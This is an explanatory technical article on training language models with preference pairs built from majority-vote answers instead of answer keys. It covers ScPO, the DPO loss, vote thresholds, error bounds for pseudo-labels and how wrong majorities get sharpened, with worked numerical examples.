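# Preference Training on Majority Answers Instead of Correct Ones

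## Background: majority answers, preference pairs and the ranking loss

Preference training on majority answers is a way to improve a language model on questions that have no answer key. The developer draws many responses to each question from the model, counts how often each final answer comes up, and trains the model to prefer a response with the most frequent answer to a response with a rare one. Nobody checks whether the frequent answer is correct, which saves work because checking by hand means working through the whole solution. A *response* is the entire text the model writes, including its reasoning. The *final answer* is the result that a program extracts from the response, such as the number after "The answer is".

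### One question, eight responses

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about a restaurant bill. A family orders an appetizer for 10 dollars and four entrees at 20 dollars each, and tips 20% of the total. How much does it spend? The food costs 90 dollars and the tip is 18, so the answer is 108. Two of the three responses printed in the paper give 108. The third gives 96 because it leaves out the appetizer and adds a tip of 16 dollars to the 80 dollars for the entrees.

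Suppose the model writes eight responses. Five end in 108, two in 96, and one, which leaves out the tip, in 90 (these counts are invented). The *vote share* of 108 is five eighths. The *sampled majority* is the most frequent final answer in the sample, even if its share is below one half, so here it is 108. Training needs a *preference pair*, which is two responses to the same question, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (ScPO), use a response with the most frequent answer as chosen and one with the least frequent answer as rejected. With an answer key, any correct response could be chosen and any wrong one rejected.

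| Final answers in the sample | Answer key | Sampled majority | Pair from the votes | Pair from the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 five times, 96 twice, 90 once | 108 | 108 | 108 over 90 | 108 over 96 or 90 |
| 96 five times, 90 twice, 108 once | 108 | 96 | 96 over 108 | 108 over 96 or 90 |

With the first set of counts, the votes produce a pair that the answer key could also have produced. The second set reverses the pair, so the only correct response is rejected because it is rare.

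The known correct answer is the *gold label*. The majority answer is a *pseudo-label*, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. The term comes from self-training, an older practice in which a classifier labels new data and then learns from its own labels. Gold labels can also be wrong, but an error such as a misprint in an answer key is unrelated to what the model tends to write. An error in a majority label is the model's own, and training on it teaches the model to repeat it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training signals, makes the general point that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

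### Why agreement can indicate correctness

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) hypothesized that frequent answers tend to be correct because a problem usually has several valid lines of reasoning that all lead to the same answer, while faulty ones are less likely to agree. ScPO relies on the same idea. In the restaurant question, a response might drop the appetizer, forget the tip or miscount the entrees. Each mistake gives a different number, so the votes for wrong answers are split while correct responses all vote for the same one.

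Wang and colleagues tested this with PaLM-540B, a Google model, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Accuracy was 56.5% with a single response and 74.4% with a vote over 40. The second figure is *majority accuracy*, the share of questions on which the majority answer over several responses is correct. *Single-sample accuracy* is the chance that one response from the model is correct. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the response, adjusted for length, and got 74.1%. The weights didn't help because the model gave its right and wrong solutions about the same probability. The improvement came from counting how many separate responses gave the same answer. Huang and colleagues found, on GSM8K training questions, that answers with a higher vote share were also more often correct.

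The assumption underneath can be stated exactly. Take one question, and let the lead Δ be the probability that the model gives the correct final answer minus the probability of its most common wrong one. *Label-free steering* (2026) contains a proof that if Δ is positive, and there are K possible answers and G independent samples, the vote fails to return the correct answer with probability at most

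$$(K-1)\,e^{-G\Delta^2/2}.$$

So the correct answer doesn't need half the votes. A model that is right three times in ten will still produce a correct majority in a large enough sample, provided that no single wrong answer reaches three in ten. (The bound is loose. With ten possible answers and a lead of 0.2 it exceeds 1 at eight samples, and at two hundred it is still about 16%. The true failure rate can be far lower.)

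If the lead is negative, more sampling makes a correct majority less likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the sampled majority from the *population majority*, the final answer that would come up most often in an unlimited sample. If a question has only two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, nine samples give a correct majority about 73% of the time and 65 samples about 95%. If the model is right 40% of the time, those figures fall to 27% and 5%. More sampling makes the sampled majority more likely to match the population majority, so when the population majority is incorrect (a *wrong majority*), the pseudo-label is more reliably wrong. The votes generally don't show which questions these are, because a decisive wrong majority looks the same as a decisive correct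 one.

Sampling answers independently does not prevent their mistakes from coinciding, because all the samples come from the same model. If that model tends to take "20% of the total" to mean 20% of the entrees, the samples will tend to make the same mistake.

Voting also needs final answers that a program can match exactly, so nearly all the evidence on majority labels comes from tasks with such answers. *Semantic Voting* (2025) names arithmetic and multiple-choice questions as the typical cases.

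### The DPO loss

A *ranking loss* is a training objective that rewards the model for scoring the chosen response above the rejected one. The usual choice in this literature is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed for human judgements about which of two responses is better. For one pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

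Here x is the question, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. The model being trained has parameters θ, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability it gives to the whole response y. The *reference model* π_ref is a fixed copy of the model, usually from the start of the *round*. A round is one cycle of sampling responses, building pairs and training on them. Each fraction therefore measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of one response. The difference in the square brackets, called the *margin*, is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that sets the scale.

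At the start of a round the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the margin becomes log 4. With β = 0.5, the value Prasad and colleagues use, σ is two thirds and the loss falls to about 0.41. The calculation doesn't depend on which response is correct, so if the labels were swapped, the same formula would favor the other response in the same way.

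The formula comes from a reinforcement-learning problem. Suppose every response has a reward r(x, y), and the aim is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). The best model multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the question. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a judge prefers one response to another with probability σ(difference in reward). The question-only term cancels in that difference, leaving β times the margin inside σ, so minimising the DPO loss amounts to making the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

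When preference pairs come from majority votes, no judge has compared the answers. The loss has the same form, but the reward it fits is the one that best accounts for a preference for frequent answers over rare ones.

The simpler alternative to a ranking loss is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and leaves out the rejected one. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, using Llama-2-70B-Chat and pairs from gold labels. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone also raised the probability of the rejected ones to nearly the same level, presumably because two solutions to one word problem share most of their wording. This is the argument for including the rejected response in the objective. On GSM8K, however, plain DPO raised accuracy from 55.6% to only 61.8%, while one round of fine-tuning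 on chosen responses raised it to 65.2%. DPO with an extra term for the probability of the chosen response reached 73.1%. ScPO keeps that extra term, so its results don't isolate the effect of the ranking loss.

Reinforcement learning on a reward does not need preference pairs. The model writes a group of responses, each response receives a score, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the common method here, weights each response by its score minus the group average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compares two rewards. The gold reward is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, and the majority-vote reward is 1 if it matches the most frequent answer in the group and 0 otherwise. The two rewards differ only when the majority answer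 is wrong. In the first set of counts in the restaurant example, the majority answer of 108 is correct, so under either reward the five responses that end in 108 get +0.77 each and the other three get −1.29 each.

Unlike fine-tuning on a fixed target, GRPO trains only on outputs that the model itself samples. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026), a study of speech recognition, explains that this can reduce the effect of bad labels, because an error that the model seldom makes appears in few samples and so gets little reinforcement. In that study, though, the labels come from a separate teacher model. When a majority label is wrong, the error is the answer that the model itself gives most often, so this protection does not apply. Because of differences like this, results from GRPO or fine-tuning may not carry over to preference pairs, even when all three use the same votes.

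### Origins

The method developed over about three years. In 2022 Wang and colleagues used the majority vote only at inference, to choose an answer without changing the model. Later that year Huang and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM-540B on its own majority answers, taken from 32 responses per question, and its majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. In April 2024 Pang and colleagues trained on preference pairs, but built them from gold labels. Four rounds raised their Llama-2 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.6% to 81.6%. Prasad and colleagues replaced the gold labels with votes in a November 2024 paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Two rounds of their method, ScPO, raised Llama-3 8B from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K, compared with 64.3% for the same model trained on pairs from gold labels. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025)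 used the vote in reinforcement learning and trained directly on benchmark questions without their labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 edition of AIME, a competition exam.

### Frequent and correct

These are large gains for a signal that contains no information from outside the model, but Wilson and colleagues describe the overall record as mixed: training on self-generated labels often recovers most of the improvement that gold labels bring, yet the same rewards can raise accuracy and then lead to collapse, or reinforce what the model already prefers regardless of correctness. *Sharpening*, the movement of probability towards answers that the model already gives often, could lead to either outcome, because it helps on questions where the frequent answer is right and does harm where it is wrong.

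Rafailov and colleagues motivated preference training with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers may want a model to know of the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers. Human preferences can select against the misconception because they come from outside the model. But if the model asserts it half the time and its other answers scatter, a majority vote over its answers selects the misconception. This raises the question of what a model learns when the label marks the most frequent answer but the goal is the correct one.

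## How votes become pairs, and how often the pairs are ordered correctly

A pair built from votes pushes the model directly towards the correct answer only if the chosen response is correct. How often that happens depends on the rule for building pairs, the number of samples and the difficulty of the questions.

### From eight responses to one pair

ScPO begins each round by sampling k responses to every question from the current model. Prasad and colleagues set k to 8 on the mathematics benchmarks. ScPO then picks the chosen response at random from those with the most frequent final answer, and the rejected response at random from those with the least frequent one. It compares only final answers, so a response that reaches 108 dollars through two mistakes that cancel out is as likely to be chosen as one that gets there by sound reasoning.

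A question yields a pair only if its most frequent answer has at least τ votes. In the first round on the mathematics benchmarks τ is 0.5k, or four votes out of eight. Each pair also gets a weight, which multiplies its entire loss:

$$w = \frac{n^+ - n^-}{k}.$$

n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of votes for the chosen and rejected answers. Five votes for 108, two for 96 and one for 90 give a weight of (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. A split of seven to one gives 0.75. A split of four to four passes the threshold but gets a weight of zero, so it has no effect on training.

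To test the weight, Prasad and colleagues trained on the same pairs with w fixed at 1. After one round, accuracy with a single response on GSM8K was 61.0% with the weight and 58.5% without it. On MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, it was 17.4% with the weight and 15.9% without it. The weight also raised majority accuracy in three of four comparisons. The exception was the second round on MATH, where majority accuracy was 24.6% with the weight and 25.6% without it.

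Training makes the model's answers more uniform, and when all eight responses to a question agree, none can serve as the rejected response. Prasad and colleagues therefore draw eight more responses at a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7 (a higher temperature makes sampling more random) and look for a rejected response among those. Such a response may contain a mistake that the model would rarely make at 0.7. They also raise τ in the second round, to 0.7k on GSM8K and 0.6k on MATH.

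### Three possible orderings

If every question has exactly one correct final answer, a pair with two different answers can rank correct over wrong, wrong over correct, or wrong over wrong. Suppose that in the restaurant example 96 gets five votes, 108 gets two and 90 gets one. ScPO prefers 96, which has the most votes, to 90, which has the fewest. Both are wrong, so the pair ranks one mistake above another.

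A different rule for choosing the rejected response would change this. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 analysis of majority pseudo-labels, reject a random response from outside the majority. With the same counts, that response ends in 108 two times out of three, and the pair then ranks a wrong answer above the correct one. ScPO's rule avoids rejecting a correct answer that has some support but isn't the most frequent. Its drawback is that when the majority is right, it rejects the rarest mistake and leaves out the most common one, which is the main competitor of the correct answer.

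Anyone with an answer key can measure the quality of the pairs by subtracting the accuracy of the rejected responses from that of the chosen ones. The chosen response is correct only in correct-over-wrong pairs and the rejected one only in wrong-over-correct pairs, so (leaving aside pairs with identical answers) this accuracy gap is

$$\text{gap} = \text{share of correct over wrong} - \text{share of wrong over correct}.$$

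Wrong-over-wrong pairs add nothing to the gap. An 18-point gap could mean that 59% of pairs are correct over wrong and 41% are wrong over correct. It could also mean that 20% are correct over wrong, 2% are wrong over correct, and the remaining 78% are wrong over wrong. These two mixtures would probably train a model quite differently.

### What the vote threshold removes

Prasad and colleagues varied the threshold on MATH and used the gold labels to measure the gap. They trained for one round at each threshold, starting from a model with 14.46% test accuracy.

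| Threshold τ | Votes needed out of 8 | Pairs | Accuracy gap (points) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1k | 1 | 6,700 | 18 | 15.44% |
| 0.3k | 3 | 2,400 | 44 | 16.34% |
| 0.5k | 4 | 1,800 | 57 | 17.36% |
| 0.7k | 6 | about 700 | 68 | 14.76% |

The lowest threshold removes nothing, because every answer in a sample has at least one vote. Stricter thresholds give better pairs but fewer of them, and test accuracy peaks at a threshold of 0.5k. Prasad and colleagues suspect that 700 pairs are too few, and too similar to one another, to train a model with eight billion parameters.

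The peak is easier to understand from the number of correct-over-wrong pairs minus the number of wrong-over-correct pairs, which equals the total number of pairs times the gap. This surplus is about 1,200 at the lowest threshold and about 1,000 at 0.5k. The 4,900 pairs removed between those settings have a surplus of fewer than 200, so they contain little net information about which answers are correct. Raising the threshold to 0.7k removes only 1,100 more pairs but halves the surplus, so many of those pairs were correct-over-wrong.

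This calculation assumes that each gap holds for all the pairs in its row, but it may not. ScPO also trains on problems written by a language model, and it uses the same vote threshold to discard those that look unanswerable. In the run at 0.5k, about 1,200 of the 1,800 pairs came from such problems, which have no answer key, so the 57-point gap presumably applies only to the other 600. The differences in test accuracy are also small. With 5,000 test questions, the sampling error on each accuracy figure is about half a point, so the overall rise and fall is more reliable than the order of neighboring settings.

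The method also uses some gold labels. Prasad and colleagues used accuracy on about 800 held-out questions with known answers to choose 0.5k and, on the mathematics benchmarks, to decide when to stop training.

### Votes compared with a reward model

Without an answer key, a developer could also order responses with a reward model, a separate model trained to score them. Prasad and colleagues compared the votes with a reward model called ArmoRM, using its highest-scoring response as chosen and its lowest-scoring one as rejected. Judged against the gold labels, ArmoRM put a wrong response above a correct one more often than the votes did on all three benchmarks, even though its training data included the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. On the third benchmark, a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic that was new to ArmoRM, the votes gave 12.3% more correct orderings.

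The votes did produce more ties, but a tie is much less harmful than a reversed pair. A tie gets a weight of zero, so it only wastes the question, while a reversed pair trains the model in the wrong direction.

Prasad and colleagues also report a high correlation between vote share and accuracy, "0.8 across the datasets", and suggest that this is why ScPO performs nearly as well as training on gold labels. The statistic is Somers' D, a rank correlation, and its values are 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic. In the version that best fits their description, every correct response is paired with every wrong one, and the statistic is the share of pairs in which the correct response has more votes minus the share in which the wrong one does. Ties pull it towards zero, which helps to explain why the GSM8K value is only 0.39 with two samples per question. With 16 samples it reaches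 0.89.

This is weaker evidence for majority labels than it looks. Prasad and colleagues computed the correlation only on the most and least frequent answers, and the two responses being compared can presumably come from different questions. For example, in a set of ten questions, the majority answer might be correct with seven votes on two questions and wrong with three votes on the other eight. If every rejected response is wrong and has one vote, then every correct response has more votes than every wrong one. The correlation is perfect, even though eight of the ten majority labels are wrong. ZebraLogic may be a mild case of this, since it has the highest correlation of the three although the untrained model solves only 11.6% of the puzzles.

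### Bias and sampling variation

Wang and colleagues turn the distinction between the sampled and the population majority into a formula for the error of a majority label. It covers questions with two possible answers and an odd number of samples. Let p be the probability that a single response is correct. Let B, the *population-majority bias*, be 1 if the population majority is wrong (p below one half) and 0 if it is correct. Let V, the *finite-rollout variation*, be the probability that the sampled majority differs from the population majority ("rollout" is another word for a sampled response). The probability U that the majority label is wrong is then

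$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V) = B + (1-2B)\,V.$$

When B is 0, the label is wrong with probability V. When B is 1, it is wrong with probability 1 − V, so it is right only if the sample happens to misrepresent the model. For k samples, Wang and colleagues show that

$$V \le e^{-2k\,(p-1/2)^2}.$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. The sampled majority can differ from the population majority only if the share of correct responses in the sample falls on the other side of one half from p, so it must stray from p by at least |p − ½|.

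The exact probabilities of a wrong label follow from the binomial distribution:

| Probability that one response is correct | 15 samples | 101 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.52 | 44% | 34% |
| 0.40 | 79% | 98% |

At p = 0.6, the bound on the failure rate is 74% with 15 samples and 13% with 101, so it captures the exponential decline but overstates the risk. When the two answers are almost equally likely, as in the middle row, adding samples reduces errors slowly. Even with 101 samples, a third of the labels are wrong, although the model produces the correct answer more often than the wrong one.

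Over a set of questions, extra samples can reduce the label error only to the share of questions with a wrong population majority. If p is 0.6 on four fifths of the questions and 0.4 on the rest, about 33% of the labels are wrong with 15 samples and 21% with 101, and more samples cannot bring the error below 20%. Wang and colleagues state the general result that, if p is at least γ away from one half on every question, the average label error with k samples differs from the share of wrong population majorities, α, by at most exp(−2kγ²).

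They extend this to training with a bound on how badly a model ranks pairs when the right order is defined by correctness rather than by the vote. The bound is the sum of the average loss on the training pairs, α, exp(−2kγ²) and a term that shrinks as the number of pairs grows. More questions reduce only the last term, more samples per question reduce only the exponential term, and neither reduces α. The bound therefore shows that neither kind of additional data guarantees protection against wrong majorities, but because it is an upper bound, it does not show that a model trained on such labels must get worse.

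Wang and colleagues also tried 16, 32 and 64 samples per question while training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 83 problems from the AMC, an American school competition. Taking more samples made both the labels and the rise in accuracy steadier, as the theory predicts for the part of the error that comes from sampling.

### More than two possible answers

Most mathematics questions have many possible answers, so the correct one can win the vote without a majority. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. With 101 samples, the most common answer is wrong less than 1% of the time. The error rate is 2% when there are only two answers and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time, although the lead is 20 points in both cases. The rate is lower with eight answers because the correct answer and any one competitor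 together get only 40% of the votes, so the difference between their counts fluctuates less.

ScPO's eight samples are far less reliable here. If ties are broken at random, the label is correct only about 52% of the time. Requiring four votes out of eight would discard 77% of the samples and raise the accuracy of the remaining labels to about 85%. Requiring six would raise accuracy to 99%, but only about one sample in ninety would pass. In the threshold study on MATH, higher thresholds also left fewer but better pairs.

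The threshold has the opposite effect if the population majority is wrong. Suppose one wrong answer has a 30% probability, and the correct answer and six other wrong answers have 10% each. The label is then correct about 7% of the time without a threshold and about 2% with a four-vote threshold. The threshold removes samples in which no answer gets enough votes, and on this question the correct answer is most likely to win the vote in those samples.

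A wrong majority label also does not always produce a reversed pair, meaning one that prefers a wrong answer to the correct one. It does when a question has only two possible answers, so U is then the share of reversed pairs. With more possible answers, both answers in a pair can be wrong, especially on hard questions, where the correct answer may not appear in the sample at all. In that case U overstates the share of reversed pairs.

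### Wrong majorities on harder questions

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the majority answer is wrong on three mathematics benchmarks, and the share rises sharply with difficulty. The paper is about reinforcement learning on votes, but this measurement concerns the labels, so it applies equally to preference pairs.

The same paper gives the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The vote was right on 65.0% of the questions in MATH-500, the easiest of the three benchmarks, 49.4% in AMC, and 19.2% in AIME 2024. It did much better than a single response on all three. On AIME 2024, it more than doubled the 7.7% accuracy of a single response, but about four in five majority answers were still wrong. With a weaker model and the 2025 edition of AIME, Wang and colleagues found that almost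 none of the majority labels were correct.

A vote threshold partly compensates for this, because votes on hard questions tend to be spread across different answers. In the first round of ScPO, about 5,300 of 6,700 training questions from GSM8K passed the threshold, compared with about 600 of 6,700 from MATH. The remaining pairs presumably come mostly from the easier questions, on which the model has the least to learn. The threshold also lets through harder questions on which the model consistently makes the same mistake.

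### Votes for code and free text

Comparing final answers doesn't work for programs, since two correct programs rarely have the same text. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) extends the vote to code by comparing the programs' outputs. A language model generates test inputs, the sampled programs run on each input, and the most frequent output becomes the expected output for that test. A mathematics question is the special case with a single test, where the expected output is the majority answer.

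Voting on each test separately can give a better label than any program in the sample. Suppose three programs are run on three test inputs and each fails on a different one. The correct output then gets two of the three votes on every test, so all three expected outputs are correct even though no program passes all three tests. A rule that accepts only programs with a perfect score would find no chosen response here. The paper raises the same problem for cases where an expected output is wrong, since a correct program then fails that test. It also reports that training first on labels from a frontier model and then on votes worked better than the reverse order. This may be because the first stage leaves the model with fewer wrong majorities, but the result doesn't establish this.

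Translations and summaries have neither a final answer nor a test to run. *Semantic Voting* replaces exact agreement with similarity of meaning. The model writes 64 responses to each input, and a small embedding model turns every response into a vector, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A clustering algorithm groups the vectors, and only the largest cluster C stays in the vote. Each response i in that cluster gets the score

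$$s_i = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C,\; j \neq i} \cos(e_i, e_j),$$

where e_i is its vector and the cosine measures how closely two vectors align. The response with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the response with the lowest score the rejected one. In effect, the score measures how typical a response is, so an unusual but excellent translation would score badly.

No gold label exists to check the order of these pairs, so the paper tests the order by training on the pairs in reverse. If the scores were unrelated to quality, swapping the chosen and rejected responses should make no difference. Training on the reversed pairs always gave worse results than training on the normal ones, and it nearly always left the model worse than before training. The paper measures quality with automatic metrics, most of which measure similarity to a reference text. The test shows that typical responses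 are better on average by these metrics, but not how many individual pairs are in the right order.

The paper also tests a rule much closer to ScPO's, which takes the chosen response from the largest cluster and the rejected one from the smallest. This rule gave considerably worse results than using similarity scores within the largest cluster. For free text, a response's position within its cluster seems to be a better guide to quality than the cluster's size.

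## What the loss does with a correctly and a wrongly ordered pair

The DPO loss has no term for correctness. Its gradient shows how this affects pairs that rank a correct answer above a wrong one and pairs that do the reverse.

### The push from a single pair

Write m for the margin, so that the loss on one pair is −log σ(βm). Differentiating with respect to the model's parameters gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\right].$$

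Gradient descent pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, both with the coefficient βσ(−βm). Rafailov and colleagues interpret σ(−βm) as a measure of how wrongly the model orders the pair. With β = 0.5, σ(−βm) is one third at a margin of log 4, one half at zero, and two thirds at −log 4.

At the start of a round every margin is zero, so each pair's coefficient is β/2 times its vote weight, or 0.25 times the vote weight at the β of 0.5 that Prasad and colleagues use. In the restaurant example, a pair with 108 chosen over 90 and a pair with 96 chosen over 108 start with equally strong pushes if their vote weights are equal, but the first pushes a correct response up and the second pushes one down. A pair with 96 chosen over 90 moves two wrong responses and affects correct ones only indirectly.

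The coefficients diverge during training. Suppose that most pairs are in the right order and the model learns something from them that makes correct solutions more likely in general. The margin on a reversed pair may then turn negative, which raises its coefficient above β/2, so the loss gives the most weight to the pairs that contradict the rest. This is sensible when the labels are reliable, since those pairs are the ones the model has yet to learn, but with majority labels some of those pairs are in the wrong order. *FocalPO* (2025) criticizes this emphasis for a different reason, that DPO rarely corrects such pairs. Dropping the coefficient isn't a safe remedy, though, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it can make the model's text degenerate.

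### Probabilistic labels sharpen without reordering

To see where all this pushing ends, it helps to simplify. Take one question and treat the model as a table that lists each final answer with its probability, where training can change every entry freely. Let p_a be the reference model's probability for answer a. Suppose also that one more sampled response settles each comparison: the developer keeps sampling until a response ends in either a or b, and that answer wins. Answer a then beats b with probability

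$$q = \frac{p_a}{p_a+p_b}.$$

Over many such comparisons, with u = βm, the average loss is −q log σ(u) − (1 − q) log σ(−u). Its derivative is σ(u) − q, so the minimum is at u = log(q/(1 − q)), a result that both Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, and Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, use as a starting point. Here q/(1 − q) is just p_a/p_b. Substituting the definition of the margin gives

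$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}-\log\frac{p_a}{p_b}\right]=\log\frac{p_a}{p_b}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_a \propto p_a^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove the general version, in which the best model multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities under the reference model by (q/(1 − q))^{1/β}. The reinforcement-learning problem behind DPO has the same solution if the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its vote share.

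The exponent is always greater than one, so training exaggerates the differences between answers but keeps their order. This is sharpening, as *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines it. With β = 0.5 the exponent is 3, so shares of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 are cubed to give about 0.091, 0.043 and 0.008. Dividing each cube by their sum gives the middle column below.

| Share before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
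|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 | under 0.001 |

If the first answer is correct, single-sample accuracy on this question rises from 45% to 64% at β = 0.5. If the second is correct, accuracy falls from 35% to 30% and the wrong majority's lead grows from 10 points to 34, so the next round's vote is more likely to be wrong. The population majority answer doesn't change in either case.

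A correct answer in second place can still gain share. An answer's share p_a grows if p_a^{1/β} is greater than the sum of p_b^{1+1/β} over all answers b. With shares of 0.42, 0.40 and 0.18 and β = 0.5, this means a share above about 0.38, so training raises the second answer to 0.44 and the first to 0.51. Single-sample accuracy on a question can therefore rise slightly while a wrong majority answer grows faster.

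### Hard labels have no finite optimum

ScPO builds at most one pair per question in each round and always prefers the more frequent answer. The probability q that this answer wins the comparison is therefore 1, which makes log(q/(1 − q)) infinite. The loss −log σ(βm) keeps falling as the margin m grows and never reaches a minimum.

Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a preference that always holds with one observed once. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that this confusion drives the implied difference in reward to infinity and the probability of the rejected response to zero relative to the chosen one, however strong the penalty for leaving the reference model. In practice, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data (ten in ScPO) and the choice of checkpoint then determine where training ends, instead of β.

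Reinforcement learning with the same penalty behaves differently because its reward is bounded. If the majority answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, the optimum at β = 0.5 multiplies the majority's share by e², or about 7.4, before rescaling. Shares of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 become 0.86, 0.09 and 0.05, and then stop changing. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that the two objectives can favor different responses. If the reference model gives the rejected response ten times the probability of the chosen one, the reinforcement-learning optimum still favors the rejected response, because a factor of 7.4 is too small to reverse the order, while DPO on a hard label continues to push towards the chosen one.

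Hard labels can therefore reorder answers, which the probabilistic ones could not. When eight answers are sampled with probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the second answer gets more votes than any other and reaches ScPO's four-vote threshold about a quarter of the time. It then becomes the preferred answer in the pair, and if the first answer is the rejected one, the table's optimum ranks the second above the first. This helps if the second answer is correct and does harm if the first is.

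ScPO's vote weight changes none of this, because multiplying the loss by a positive number leaves the direction of the gradient alone and the optimum still at infinity. Qu and colleagues give the general formula. If g⁺ is the weight on labels that prefer a and g⁻ the weight on labels that prefer b, the optimum becomes

$$u^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g^+}{g^-}.$$

Weights can move the optimum only where both label orders occur and get different weights, a property some noise-corrected losses use. A question with a single ScPO pair has only one order, so its weight cannot move the optimum, but it does change how strongly that question affects the shared parameters compared with others. At the start of a round, the coefficient is 0.19 for a seven-to-one split and 0.125 for a five-to-one split, so a wrong majority with the first split has 1.5 times the effect of a correct majority with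 the second.

### A correct answer outside the pair

The correct answer is often neither the most frequent nor the least frequent one in the sample, so it is not in the pair. In the table model, each answer a has a score z_a, called a logit, and its probability is e^{z_a} divided by the sum of e^{z_b} over all answers b. That sum cancels in the difference log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻), which leaves z⁺ − z⁻. A gradient step therefore raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected one by the same amount, and leaves every other logit unchanged, including that of a correct answer outside the pair.

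Because the probabilities must add up to one, training on a pair also changes the shares of answers outside it. Suppose, with the same shares as before, that the first answer is chosen and the third rejected, and that training raises the chosen logit by 0.5 and lowers the rejected one by 0.5. This multiplies 0.45 by 1.65 and 0.20 by 0.61. The total is then 1.21, and dividing by it gives shares of about 0.61, 0.29 and 0.10. If the second answer is correct, its share falls from 0.35 to 0.29 even though it was never the rejected answer. If the first answer is correct, the same mechanism lowers the share of the most common wrong answer, which partly offsets ScPO's tendency to reject the rarest one. Whenever the chosen answer is initially at least as frequent as the rejected one, every answer outside the pair loses the same proportion of its share.

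But the loss doesn't require this outcome. The step above produces a margin of 1. Lowering the rejected logit by 1 and leaving the chosen logit alone produces the same margin and the same loss of 0.47, but the shares become 0.52, 0.40 and 0.08, so the correct answer in second place gains. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows formally that the loss in IPO, a relative of DPO that aims at a fixed, finite margin, determines the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses but not the probability of a third. In a counterexample from *Preference learning made easy* (2025), the reference model produces only two acceptable responses and the data compare only those two. A model can then improve on the DPO objective while mostly producing a third response far worse than either.

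The effect on answers outside the pair therefore depends on how the model's parameters connect responses to one another, as well as on the loss. In a table of response probabilities, the only connection is that the probabilities must sum to one.

### Where the table model breaks down

A language model assigns probabilities to whole responses rather than keeping a table of final answers. Thousands of responses can end in 108, and the loss acts on one of them. A solution of a hundred words might have a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, so doubling it barely changes the vote share of 108. Accuracy changes only because training on one response also changes the probability of others. The table is based on the assumption that this change spreads to all responses with the same final answer, but it could equally spread to similarly worded responses with any final answer, or to other questions.

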